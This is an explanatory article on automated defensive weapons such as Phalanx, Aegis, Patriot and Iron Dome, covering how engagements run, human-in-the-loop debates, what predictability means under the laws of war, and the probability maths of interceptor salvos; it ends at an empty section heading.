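# Automated defensive weapons already in use: what predictable performance means and where it breaks down

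## Weapons that fire without approval of each shot

Automated defensive weapons are guns and missile launchers that can detect an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft, select it as a target and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Warships carry them as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. Armies set them up beside air bases and cities, and some tanks carry small ones on the turret. People still choose where the weapon stands, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on, and usually someone sits at a console and can stop it.

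The idea of weapons that fire without approval of each shot is about half a century old. Navies had built their air defences mainly against aircraft until 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles that flew low over the water. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the development of a series of fast-reacting close-range weapons to that attack, including the Soviet AK-630M gun (in service from 1979) and the American Phalanx (1980). Navies still use modernised versions of both.

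The most useful survey of the spread of such weapons is Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), which describes 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 for short range, 11 for the defence of an area and 6 against ballistic missiles. Other totals differ because they measure different things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute finds 89 states with air-defence systems of any kind, while Scharre (2018), an American analyst of autonomous weapons, counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision. None of these totals shows how many countries actually leave the weapons on automatic, and nobody outside the armed forces has that number. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, his 2023 submission to the British parliament, Watts concedes that researchers generally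 cannot verify from open sources what part an operator plays in authorising a strike.

### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is one complete action against one target, from detection to the result of the shot. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Navy specification for ship manuals, divides it into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, engagement, and assessment. Suppose a missile comes over the horizon, 5 metres above the waves, towards a frigate whose Phalanx gun is in automatic mode. In that mode, the gun fires on any target that meets its preset rules unless an operator stops it.

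The search radar sends out pulses and receives echoes from everything they strike, including waves, rain and birds as well as the missile. Software discards echoes below a threshold that engineers chose. With a low threshold, the system registers waves as contacts, but with a high one it doesn't detect a small missile until the missile is close. In the account of Phalanx that Watts and Bode reproduce, the search radar detects the threat at about 10 miles.

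A single echo gives little more than a position. When later echoes line up with it, the software opens a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Aegis is the American combat system that links a warship's radars, computers and weapons. Its computers merge data from several sensors into one track file, as Watermolen (2025) explains in *The shield of the fleet*, written for the U.S. Navy. People also decided long beforehand how many echoes make a track and how long a track lasts without a new one.

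The system then classifies the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft or ballistic missile. A system that relies on radar alone has no picture of the object, so it compares the object's speed, height and heading with limits that engineers or crews have entered. An object flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, just above the sea, fits the limits for an anti-ship missile.

Bode and Watts describe two further checks. The system compares the object's position and course with approved engagement zones, which staff prepare from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is much stronger evidence of a friend than silence is of an enemy, because airliners do not carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's equipment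 may be broken. Crews of air-defence systems have shot down both airliners and allied jets.

If several threats arrive together (a raid), the computer ranks them by time to impact and by what commanders want to protect. For example, the software in Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery saves its interceptors (the missiles or shells that destroy a threat) for rockets heading towards people or sites that someone has designated as valuable. In a group of ships, each target must also be assigned to a ship and a weapon, as Phillips points out in an account of naval air defence.

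The next step is the decision to fire, which in automatic mode a person has already made in general form. The software fires if the track is inside the zone, fast enough, closing, within reach and has not answered IFF. ARI, an American policy group, emphasizes this in an April 2026 paper, which describes Aegis and Patriot as running on fixed if-then code, so that engineers can in principle trace any output back to its input. The navy calls the preset instructions doctrine. Under the same specification for manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. An Aegis ship that fires automatically is thus carrying out a standing order written by people who could not see the target it would apply to.

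Guidance depends on the weapon. Phalanx has a second radar that locks onto the target at about 5 miles and directs the gun, which opens fire at about 2 miles. Missiles need steering in flight, and many of those on Aegis ships home in on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target. The number of illuminating radars therefore limits how many missiles can be in their last seconds of flight at once. The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* gives four such radars for a cruiser and three for a destroyer. The newer SM-6 missile has its own radar, which eases that limit.

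Last, the system determines whether the shot succeeded by tracking whether the object falls, breaks up, turns away, or keeps coming. Phalanx fires until its software registers a kill, then switches to the next threat or stops. People set the criterion for a kill in advance, and an error means the gun either wastes rounds on wreckage or stops firing at a live missile.

### The time budget

The usual reason for handing over the decision to fire is lack of time, and simple arithmetic shows how far that reason goes. A radar cannot see a low missile until it clears the curve of the Earth. With heights in metres and an allowance for the slight bending of radar waves in air, the horizon distance in kilometres is roughly

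4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

For a radar 15 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres. The table shows the time left before impact at that distance and at the distances in the Phalanx account, for a missile just below the speed of sound (300 metres per second) and one at about twice the speed of sound (700 metres per second).

| Point in the engagement | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 700 m/s |
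|---|---|---|---|
| Missile clears the horizon | 25 km | 84 s | 36 s |
| Phalanx search radar picks it up | 16 km (10 miles) | 54 s | 23 s |
| Fire-control radar locks on | 8 km (5 miles) | 27 s | 11 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.2 km (2 miles) | 11 s | 5 s |
| Inner edge of a short-range gun's reach | 1 km | 3 s | 1.4 s |

The machine uses some of this time to go from detecting a target to engaging it. Watts and Bode collect these reaction times from makers and the trade press. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun takes 5 to 6 seconds, the French Crotale missile 6, and the Russian Pantsir 4 to 6. The faster missile covers 4.2 kilometres in 6 seconds.

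If a person needs 10 seconds to read the display and approve the shot, the faster missile travels another 7 kilometres in that time. When the radar detects a single missile as soon as it clears the horizon, the missile is still 14 kilometres away after both the system's processing and the person's approval. There is therefore time for human approval in this case, but not when conditions are worse. If waves hide the missile until it is 8 kilometres away, it is 3.8 kilometres away by the time the system has taken its own 6 seconds, and the gun has to open fire less than a second later. If four such missiles arrive at once, a crew that handles them one at a time has only 9 seconds for each, even with the full 36 seconds available. A gun with a range of only 1 to 2 kilometres can fire at the faster missile for a total of 1.4 to 3 seconds, which is too short for anyone to approve individual bursts.

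Ballistic missiles pose the same difficulty at greater range. John Hawley, who has studied the American Patriot system and worked on its development, considers those engagements too complex and too short for direct human participation. Bode and Watts quote him on this but are more suspicious of the argument from speed. They call the "need" for faster reactions something like a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each gain in machine speed makes the human look slower and justifies the next step. Their criticism has some merit for longer-range systems, where designers and commanders have some choice about how early to involve a person. It is hard to see how it applies to a gun whose useful range a missile crosses in three seconds, because the attacker sets the missile's speed.

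### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until they approve, and "on the loop" if it will fire unless they stop it. If the weapon fires with nobody in a position to intervene, people are "out of the loop".

Britain's Rapier missile shows how much a human in the loop used to do. Its radar found the aircraft, but a soldier then searched for it through a telescope and used a joystick to keep the crosshairs on it while the missile flew. By contrast, the designers of an Indian ballistic-missile defence have described it as so automated that a human may be needed only to abort an interception.

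Most of the argument is about systems between full human control and full autonomy. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey: (1) a person deliberates about a target before attacking; (2) a person picks from a list of targets that a program offers; (3) a program picks the target and a person must approve it; (4) a program picks and a person has a limited time to veto; (5) a program picks and attacks without human involvement. They class the third step as "on the loop", although by the plainer definition it is "in the loop". Their reason is that an operator with five seconds and no independent view of the target will nearly always approve, which is much the same as declining to veto. The difference still matters when the operator is distracted, confused or dead, because a system that needs approval will then hold fire, while one that only allows a veto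 will shoot.

The American definition makes none of these distinctions. The Department of Defense directive, which Watts quotes, calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition whether or not a sailor is watching, though the same policy exempts such defensive systems from its special review.

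### The main systems and how crews use them

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars on one mount. By 2017 its makers had produced about 850 for 24 states. It has manual and automatic modes, and crews use the automatic one when they expect to have too little time to deliberate. Sources disagree about what happens in practice. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, from August 2025, describes the gun as shooting at fast incoming objects with no human permission or input. A British defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament in 2014 that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". These accounts can both be true if authorising means switching the gun to automatic for a given period, but Lord Astor did not explain what he meant. The safest description is that automatic fire is an available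 mode, and the one the designers intended for use against missiles. Against small boats, early versions of the current model needed a person to point the gun.

The U.S. Army uses a land version, Centurion, to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and sent the first to Iraq as early as 2005. It keeps the automatic mode, but the base around it has friendly aircraft overhead and people under the line of fire. The manufacturer, Raytheon, lists camera stations that let operators identify and confirm threats, both on land and against boats and helicopters at sea. The open sources do not establish how often crews on land have let the gun fire without that confirmation.

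Aegis is much larger, a command system for a whole ship and often for the ships around it. Its main radar can follow more than 100 targets, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". In Watermolen's description, operators select the weapon, and the computer works out timing and intercept points. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which builds the system, told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the first day, and that the crew chooses how autonomously it runs based on how much they trust it. He expects them to rely on command by negation, in which the system proceeds unless the officer forbids it. Automatic fire is therefore one available mode on Aegis, along with many less automated settings. American ships without Aegis can have a similar choice. According to Defense Industry Daily,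 their Ship Self-Defense System either recommends a sequence of shots and decoys to the crew or, in automatic mode, carries it out.

Patriot is the U.S. Army's truck-borne missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, with a crew of three in its control station. Some published descriptions have a human making the final launch decision and others have the system operating almost alone, mostly because they describe different modes. In semi-automatic mode, Hawley writes in a paper for the CNAS (2017) series on autonomous weapons, Patriot is "still very much an operator-in-the-loop system", with better computer support than its predecessors had. He treats automatic mode as a break from that approach. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its control logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Patriot has since used that logic in skies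 that also contain aeroplanes. Automatic fire became more useful in the late 1980s, when software upgrades let Patriot intercept short-range ballistic missiles.

Sources disagree about whether Iron Dome fires without human approval. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* credits it with a completely autonomous defensive mode, and other analysts quoted by Watts and Bode call it fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. But a 2020 Pentagon news report on a visit to Israel said the system always has a human in the loop, with software that either recommends a shot or does not. Early in development, Israeli officials had described both possibilities and wanted a mixture that would depend on the situation. General Zvika Haimovich commanded Israel's air defences in March 2018, when a battery launched interceptors at machine-gun fire. He blamed an over-sensitive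 system, denied any human error, and said "we had five seconds to decide", which suggests that a person was involved in the decision, at least that night, with hardly any time to make it. An automatic mode very probably exists, but whether Israeli crews use it routinely remains in dispute, and officials' descriptions of actual practice point towards rapid human approval.

Vehicle protection systems are the clearest example of weapons that fire without approval of each shot. Trophy, an Israeli system on Israeli and some American tanks, has small radars around the turret that detect an approaching rocket or anti-tank missile. A computer works out whether it will hit the tank, and a launcher fires a burst of metal fragments into its path. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, about as long as a person needs to react to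 a flash of light. The crew can switch the system on or off, but while it is on, it must normally fire automatically. Bode and Watts acknowledge that such systems have autonomous features but left them out of their survey to keep its purpose clear, so automatic fire is more common than their 28 systems suggest.

### The turn to drones

Large numbers of small drones make it harder for a human to approve each shot, even though the drones are mostly slower than anti-ship missiles, which should make approval easier. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a conference that swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. He wanted a system that could identify a threat, choose the right interceptor or jammer and defeat it without involving a human. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to,"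 he said, as Defense One reported.

Gainey was describing an aim, and it is less clear whether equipment already in the field fires without approval. The U.S. Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a vehicle-mounted system that combines radar, cameras, a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30-millimetre gun and tracks threats much faster than a person can. In March 2025 the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give MADIS more autonomy and a small interceptor drone. Defense One treats MADIS as evidence that defence on land is gradually becoming more autonomous, but does not report that the system fires without approval.

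Classifying targets is also harder for a drone defence than it was for the original Phalanx. In open water, almost nothing harmless flies at a warship at 300 metres per second. Over a town, a hostile drone may have the size and speed of a bird or a hobbyist's toy, and they are hard to tell apart by radar alone. That is why Thales, the French manufacturer, added a thermal camera to the Crotale missile system it supplied to Finland. Watermolen reports that the U.S. Navy also now uses machine learning to filter noise from Aegis radar data, and names cheap drones as a case where it helps. This complicates the contrast ARI draws between older weapons with fixed rules and newer ones with trained models. An Aegis ship's rule for opening fire may still be an if-then statement that an officer can read, but a trained model now helps to determine which objects the rule is applied to.

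## What "predictable" means for a weapon

An officer who can read an Aegis ship's rule for opening fire may still have no idea when the ship will fire, or at what. Whether that makes the weapon unpredictable depends on what one means by the word, which can stand for at least four different claims:

- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- A known success rate: someone knows how often the weapon succeeds over many engagements.
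- Foresight of the engagement: the operator can tell beforehand what the weapon will do this time.
- Foresight of side effects: the operator can tell beforehand what will happen to people and property nearby.

A weapon can be predictable and still perform badly. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what a system will do, whether the outcome is right or wrong. For example, a gun that never fires at anything slower than 200 metres per second will predictably fail to stop a slower drone from hitting the ship.

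### A shot at nothing

An invented and simplified case shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A frigate has its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fires at any track that is closing on the ship at more than 200 metres per second, lies inside the permitted zone, is within 3.2 kilometres and has not answered IFF. In rough weather the radar picks up an echo from a wave 3.8 kilometres away. A second later it picks up a different wave at 3.5 kilometres, and a second after that another at 3.2. Because the three echoes are in a line, the tracking software treats them as one object moving at 300 metres per second and calculates that it will hit the ship in about 11 seconds. Waves do not answer IFF, so the track meets all four conditions and the gun fires.

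The gun's behaviour is repeatable. An engineer could replay the recorded radar data and get a shot every time, and could show that every step followed the design. But the operator, who was looking at an empty sea three seconds earlier, had no way to predict the shot.

Perhaps the operator should have known that rough seas can produce false tracks, but knowing how often they occur is much more useful at headquarters than at the console. Suppose a false track convincing enough to trigger the gun appears on average once every 2,000 hours in automatic mode. A navy with 40 such ships, each spending 500 hours a year in that mode, can expect about ten firings at false tracks a year, and nearly always between 4 and 16. An operator has a 1 in 200 chance of seeing one during a ten-hour watch and cannot tell which watch it will be. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021)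 describes such failures in autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

The success rate may not include the false shots. If the navy measures success by launching target missiles at a ship and counting how many the gun stops, a gun that stops nine out of ten gets the same score even if it also fires at waves.

The side effects depend on what lies in the line of fire. The navy only loses some ammunition if it is empty water, but sailors may die if it is another frigate two kilometres away. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine's hardware and software restrict what it can do, however unpredictable it is within those limits. A gun with a reach of a few kilometres cannot hit a town 50 kilometres away, no matter how badly its tracker has gone wrong. A captain in an empty ocean can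 therefore predict the damage very well even when the next shot is hard to predict, which probably helps to explain why navies accept automatic fire at sea.

### Reliability, foresight and understanding

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, distinguishes reliability from predictability. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as how consistently a weapon works as intended, without malfunctions or unintended effects. It defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in given circumstances, including its effects. In the narrow sense, this means knowing how the system does its task, and in the broad sense it means knowing the outcome.

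The broad sense covers both kinds of foresight. The narrow sense is close to repeatability, but a crew could know that a system always gives the same output for the same input without knowing how it produces that output. Reliability is close to a success rate, but people can disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, the gun that shot at the wave was unreliable by the ICRC's definition because it had an unintended effect, but a maintenance log would show no fault.

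The ICRC illustrates the gap with anti-radar loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive at it. Even if such a weapon finds a radar every time and attacks only one type of signal, its user does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be beside it. An ageing interceptor may have the opposite problem if it goes for the aircraft its crew expects but its motor lights only four times in five.

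The ICRC concludes from examples like the loitering weapon that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place the user does not know. That is true, but it matters much more for some weapons than for others. A captain who switches on automatic fire for ten minutes in an empty ocean does not know which missile the gun will shoot at, but only needs to know that nothing except a missile can set it off. If every possible shot is acceptable, knowing what those shots are can largely replace knowing which one the gun will take. The wave and the frigate two kilometres away are a problem because they add unwanted shots to the possible ones.

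Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements. A military AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow. A system can meet either requirement without the other. Someone who has watched a sealed system for long enough may forecast its behaviour well without knowing why it behaves that way. An engineer who understands every line of the gun's software still could not have warned the operator about the wave.

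Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that operators mostly don't need to understand existing weapons. Close-in guns select targets mainly by speed and heading, and a sailor who knows when the gun works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain its choices. Wood extends the point to opaque AI by comparing it with animals in combat roles, arguing that a person who can predict such a system's behaviour can work well with it without a full explanation. He thinks explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system or investigate why it has done something strange. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that users who don't understand a system sufficiently also lose predictability.

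Much of this disagreement depends on how familiar the circumstances are. A crew that has run its gun for years in the North Sea knows how it behaves there without needing a theory of how it works. If the ship moves to a strait under a busy air route, that experience is no longer enough. To work out that a friendly jet diving towards the ship would fit the gun's targeting rule, a sailor has to know that the gun selects targets by speed and heading, which watching it perform doesn't teach. Wood expects training to teach crews when a weapon will and won't work, but trainers can only teach circumstances that somebody has already met or reasoned through. Article 36 is therefore right about unfamiliar conditions, although Wood is right about familiar ones. The understanding a crew needs is fairly modest, and includes things like speed limits that can be learned without reading source code.

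### The circumstances behind every claim

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the IEET, an American institute for technology ethics, states that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Predictability comes in degrees, and a weapon's degree of predictability holds within the limits of the task it was built for. A complete claim therefore has the form "in circumstances C, the weapon will do B with probability p". A crew can learn very little from p without knowing C.

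A weapon's overall success rate can be accurate for its trials but too high for a war, because the rate depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a hypothetical weapon stops 95% of missiles in calm seas and 60% in rough ones. If 90% of its trials took place in calm seas, its overall score is 91.5%. If a war then brings rough seas 60% of the time, the same weapon with the same software stops 74%.

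For automated defensive weapons, a claim of predictability needs to specify at least five things:

- The type of target. A speed limit that suits anti-ship missiles excludes slow drones, and a criterion that suits aircraft may not fit a ballistic missile.
- The surroundings, including weather and coastline. The ICRC considers airspace and the undersea generally less complex than other environments, which is one reason why aircraft autopilots are easier to make predictable than self-driving cars. A gun loses part of that advantage when its target flies 5 metres above the waves.
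- Other traffic. In an empty ocean a gun can safely treat silence in reply to an IFF question as a sign of an enemy, because there is nobody else to hit, but under an airline route the same rule in the same software can kill people.
- The state of the system: its mode, the doctrine in its computers, its faults and its remaining ammunition.
- The crew, who enter the doctrine, choose when to switch to automatic and may or may not step in.

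People tend to predict what a weapon will do from its design and overlook the state it is in. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the U.S. Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system could have fired on its own, but the crew had set it to require permission, as was normal in peacetime. Their interceptors had only begun to climb when the missiles struck. A prediction based only on Aegis's capabilities would have been wrong. Montgomery also argues that people must perceive a machine's actions as predictable before they will trust it. Such trust can be mistaken, since a crew may find a weapon predictable only because nothing unusual has happened on their watch.

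A forecast of a weapon's performance also needs to include the crew. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes performance and safety as results of the interaction between tasks, systems and users, so a forecast that covers only the machine leaves out part of the outcome. For example, if a gun is certain to fire unless somebody stops it, we can predict whether it will fire only as well as we can predict whether somebody will stop it.

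Commanders can also narrow the circumstances in which a weapon operates autonomously. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, the environment, the area and the length of time, and notes that forces mostly switch on automatic modes for limited periods. At the invented rate of one false track in 2,000 hours, ten minutes in automatic mode has a 1 in 12,000 chance of firing at a false track, compared with 1 in 200 for the ten-hour watch. That calculation assumes the ten minutes are typical, but captains switch to automatic mode in unusual conditions, when wreckage, decoys and other ships' missiles may fill the air.

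An enemy makes the gun's performance harder to predict because it chooses the circumstances. Unlike waves, an opposing navy studies the gun's speed limit and will try to attack in ways the rule does not cover. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives spoofing, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than similar technology is in peacetime. Predictability can also be a disadvantage to the side that owns the weapon, because an enemy who knows the firing rule can predict when the gun will not fire.

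### Foresight and due care

Predictability matters under the laws of war. The principle of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A rifleman can apply that principle while looking at the target, but an officer who switches on a weapon's automatic mode has to apply it before the targets appear. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC therefore says that commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings, and wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently foresee.

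No weapon could pass that test if it were taken literally, since a radar can always produce a false track and a friendly aircraft's radio can always break. The ICRC softens the test by asking commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. That brings it close to due care, the effort a conscientious commander owes to people an attack might harm. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo discuss the relation between predictability, distinction and due care in a 2022 paper, which Wood (2025) cites.

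In the case of the frigate, due care requires the captain to foresee that rough seas can cause the gun to fire at waves, and to act on that. The captain could block the gun from firing in the direction of the other ship, require approval for each shot until an attack looks likely, or raise the threshold at which the radar registers an echo. A captain who did none of this would be at fault for the shot at the wave, even though nobody could have foreseen that particular shot.

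Each precaution has a drawback. A higher threshold, for example, delays the detection of small missiles. Wood assumes in his 2024 paper that well-meaning forces will set their weapons cautiously, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer wrong shots. That seems reasonable for a weapon that searches for targets. For a ship's last defence, the pressure is to accept more wrong shots in return for fewer misses, because a single missed missile can sink the ship with everybody on board.

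*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how, when and where forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing ones. It says the important question is when commanders must take greater care. Blanchard and colleagues add that any ban on unpredictable weapons would be difficult in practice, because predictability is a matter of degree and there is no obvious place to draw the line. They also argue against judging predictability alone, since a highly unpredictable system may be acceptable if its effects are negligible. The gun firing into empty water is close to such a case. For defensive weapons, then, good foresight of side effects can make up for considerable uncertainty about the shot itself, but it doesn't protect a crew whose gun is firing at a wave when a real missile arrives.

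### Fixed rules and trained models

Many people consider older weapons with fixed rules predictable and newer ones that learn from data unpredictable, and they are largely right. As the ICRC's 2019 report explains, engineers fix the behaviour of rule-based software when they design it, so an officer who sees a minimum speed of 200 metres per second knows that the gun will not fire on a track moving at 50. A machine-learning system builds its own model from examples, and often neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what it has learned. Some systems keep learning in use, so a weapon may behave differently in the evening than it did that morning.

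A fixed rule's advantage over a trained classifier is that a person can work out the rule's output for an input that nobody has tried. Both normally give the same output for the same input, provided the classifier is no longer being trained. The ICRC notes that developers of most civilian systems stop the training before they put the system to use.

Weapons that follow fixed rules become harder to predict as their software grows. A weapon with 20 three-position settings has about 3.5 billion possible configurations, and no crew will have seen more than a handful of them. The ICRC warns that more sensors and more complicated algorithms reduce predictability even when every rule is fixed.

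A simple rule does not guarantee foreseeable results either. An anti-personnel landmine follows a very simple rule, exploding when something above a certain weight presses on it. The ICRC uses it as an example of a device that can be highly reliable and entirely predictable in how it works, even though nobody can tell who will step on it or when. Because of that uncertainty, mines killed and injured so many civilians that states agreed to a treaty against them in 1997. The rule's simplicity is part of the problem, because a mine that responds only to weight cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Similarly, a weapon that identifies targets only by speed and heading cannot distinguish a missile from a friendly jet that matches on both, and it will make the same mistake every time.

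## How performance is expressed as a number

When a navy or army orders a weapon, a claim of the form "in circumstances C, the weapon will do B with probability p" becomes a requirement the builder must meet. The STAT T&E COE (2012), an American military centre for test statistics, describes the typical requirement for a warship defending itself against small boats in a narrow waterway. The ship must kill each boat in a raid of X boats, with a stated probability, before that boat comes within Y yards. If the requirement left out Y, a gun that destroyed boats ten yards from the hull would pass, and if it left out X, the builder could test the weapon against one boat at a time.

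Some requirements are harder to interpret. In the 1990s, the planned American defence against long-range missiles had to provide "95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of the incoming attack", with four interceptors per target. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, takes this to mean a 95% chance that no more than one of 20 warheads gets through. On that reading, the chance that none gets through is only about two in three, which is lower than most readers would guess from the requirement.

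### From detection to destruction

The basic number is the kill probability, the chance that one interceptor destroys its target under stated conditions. It is the product of the chances at each step of the engagement, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(kill) = P(detected) × P(correct track | detected) × P(launch | correct track) × P(guided close enough | launch) × P(destroyed | close enough)

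In an invented example, the five steps of a shot have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93, which multiply to 0.80. One shot in five fails, even though no single step fails more than 7% of the time. A perfect warhead, raising the last value to 1, would increase the result only to 0.86.

The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on success at all the steps before it. Suppose half of the incoming missiles are large and half are small. The radar detects all the large ones and 60% of the small ones, or 80% overall. The interceptor's warhead would also destroy all the large ones and 60% of the small ones, again 80% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 64%, but the weapon stops every large missile and 36% of the small ones, which is 68% overall. The 64% figure is too low because the radar misses only small missiles, which the warhead is less likely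 to destroy. Five in eight of the detected missiles are large, so the warhead destroys 85% of the detected missiles, and 0.8 × 0.85 gives the correct 68%.

Multiplying the averages underestimates the weapon's performance in that example, but it can also overestimate it. If the missiles that are easier to detect are harder to destroy, the weapon stops 60% of all the missiles, but multiplying the averages still gives 64%.

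In Wilkening's model, one term covers detection, tracking, classification and the link that passes track data to the interceptors, because a failure in any of these spoils every shot at the target. Another term, the single-shot kill probability, covers factors that affect only one interceptor. Designers in the 1990s hoped for a single-shot kill probability of 0.80 to 0.85, but Wilkening puts Patriot's figure in the 1991 Gulf War at 0.25 at best.

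### Salvos and raids

A battery can make up for imperfect interceptors by firing a salvo, two or more at the same target. If one interceptor has kill probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the misses are independent, all n interceptors miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each shot independently has a probability p = 0.8 of stopping the target, the chance that two shots both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of stopping it is 0.96. A third shot raises that to 0.992.

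If each shot has probability p of stopping its target and each target gets n shots, the chance of stopping a whole raid of N targets is [1 − (1 − p)^n]^N. For ten targets, two shots each and p = 0.8, this is 0.96^10, or about 66%. A defence that stops 96% of missiles therefore lets at least one through in about a third of ten-missile raids. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that Iran's first launches in June 2025 had 40 or more missiles at a time, and that those of the last two days had five or fewer. A defence that stops 96% of missiles would stop all five 82% of the time, but all forty only 20% of the time.

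Firing both interceptors at once also wastes most of the second ones. A battery that fires one, checks the result and fires again only after a miss reaches the same 0.96 with an average of 1.2 interceptors per target instead of 2. Wilkening calls this "shoot-look-shoot" and notes that it requires a reliable judgement of whether the first shot worked and enough time for another. A ship often lacks both when a supersonic missile is 11 seconds away.

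The salvo formula also assumes that the second shot is as likely to kill the target as the first, and Wilkening gives reasons it may not be. A near miss can knock the target off course or change how it looks to a sensor. A radar that guides many interceptors at once may guide each one less well, and one interceptor's seeker can home in on the interceptor ahead of it instead of the target. The general version of the formula therefore uses a separate kill probability for each shot, given that all earlier shots have failed.

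### When interceptors fail together

Common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several interceptors fail together, is a more serious problem. An enemy jammer might blind all of them, or the software might classify the incoming missile as a decoy and launch none. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared cause defeats every interceptor in a raid, and that the average kill probability of a single shot is still 0.8. Each shot must then succeed with probability 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84, the other 95% of the time. Two shots stop a target with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.16²), or about 0.93, and firing more shots cannot raise this above 0.95.

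| Shots per target | One target stopped, independent misses | One target stopped, 5% shared cause | All ten stopped, independent misses | All ten stopped, 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 11% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.946 | 92% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.949 | 98% | 94% |

With two shots per target, the shared cause raises the chance of stopping all ten missiles from 66% to 74%. This is because the average is held at 0.8, so when many of the misses fall together in a few disastrous raids, fewer occur in the rest. But the shared cause also makes it far more likely that all ten missiles get through. The chance is about one in 100 trillion with independent misses and 5% with the shared cause.

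An average can't show this because it adds up hits and misses without recording which ones happened together. Both weapons score 80% over a long series of single shots. In a raid of ten missiles, the first lets through 0.4 on average and the second 0.74, but a commander who saw only "0.74" would be unlikely to realize that the second weapon usually lets none through and one time in twenty lets through all ten. How much this matters depends on what the weapon protects. The captain of a frigate that one missile can sink may reasonably prefer the second weapon, which has a 74% chance of letting none through. The first may suit a city better, since a city can absorb one hit far better than ten.

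Wilkening reaches the first half of this conclusion, that common failures limit what extra interceptors can achieve. For a defence to stop all of ten warheads with probability 0.8, the shared term has to be at least 0.978, however many interceptors the defence fires. But his raid formula multiplies the results for separate warheads as if a shared failure struck each one independently. If the 5% cause struck each missile independently, the chance of stopping all ten with two shots each would be 47%, and the chance of all ten getting through would again be practically zero. Treating the failures as independent may be reasonable for a radar that overlooks one warhead, but it is hard to defend for a broken data link, which Wilkening also includes in the shared term and which would presumably affect the whole raid.

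A second, separate defence helps only if it doesn't share a weakness with the first. Two layers that each stop 97% of warheads stop 99.9% between them, enough to stop all of 100 warheads about nine times in ten. If 1% of warheads could defeat both layers for the same reason, they would stop all 100 only about one time in three. Wilkening notes that his example of layered defence against 100 warheads works only if failures common to both layers stay below about 0.1%, and that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions.

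### The Navy's probability of raid annihilation

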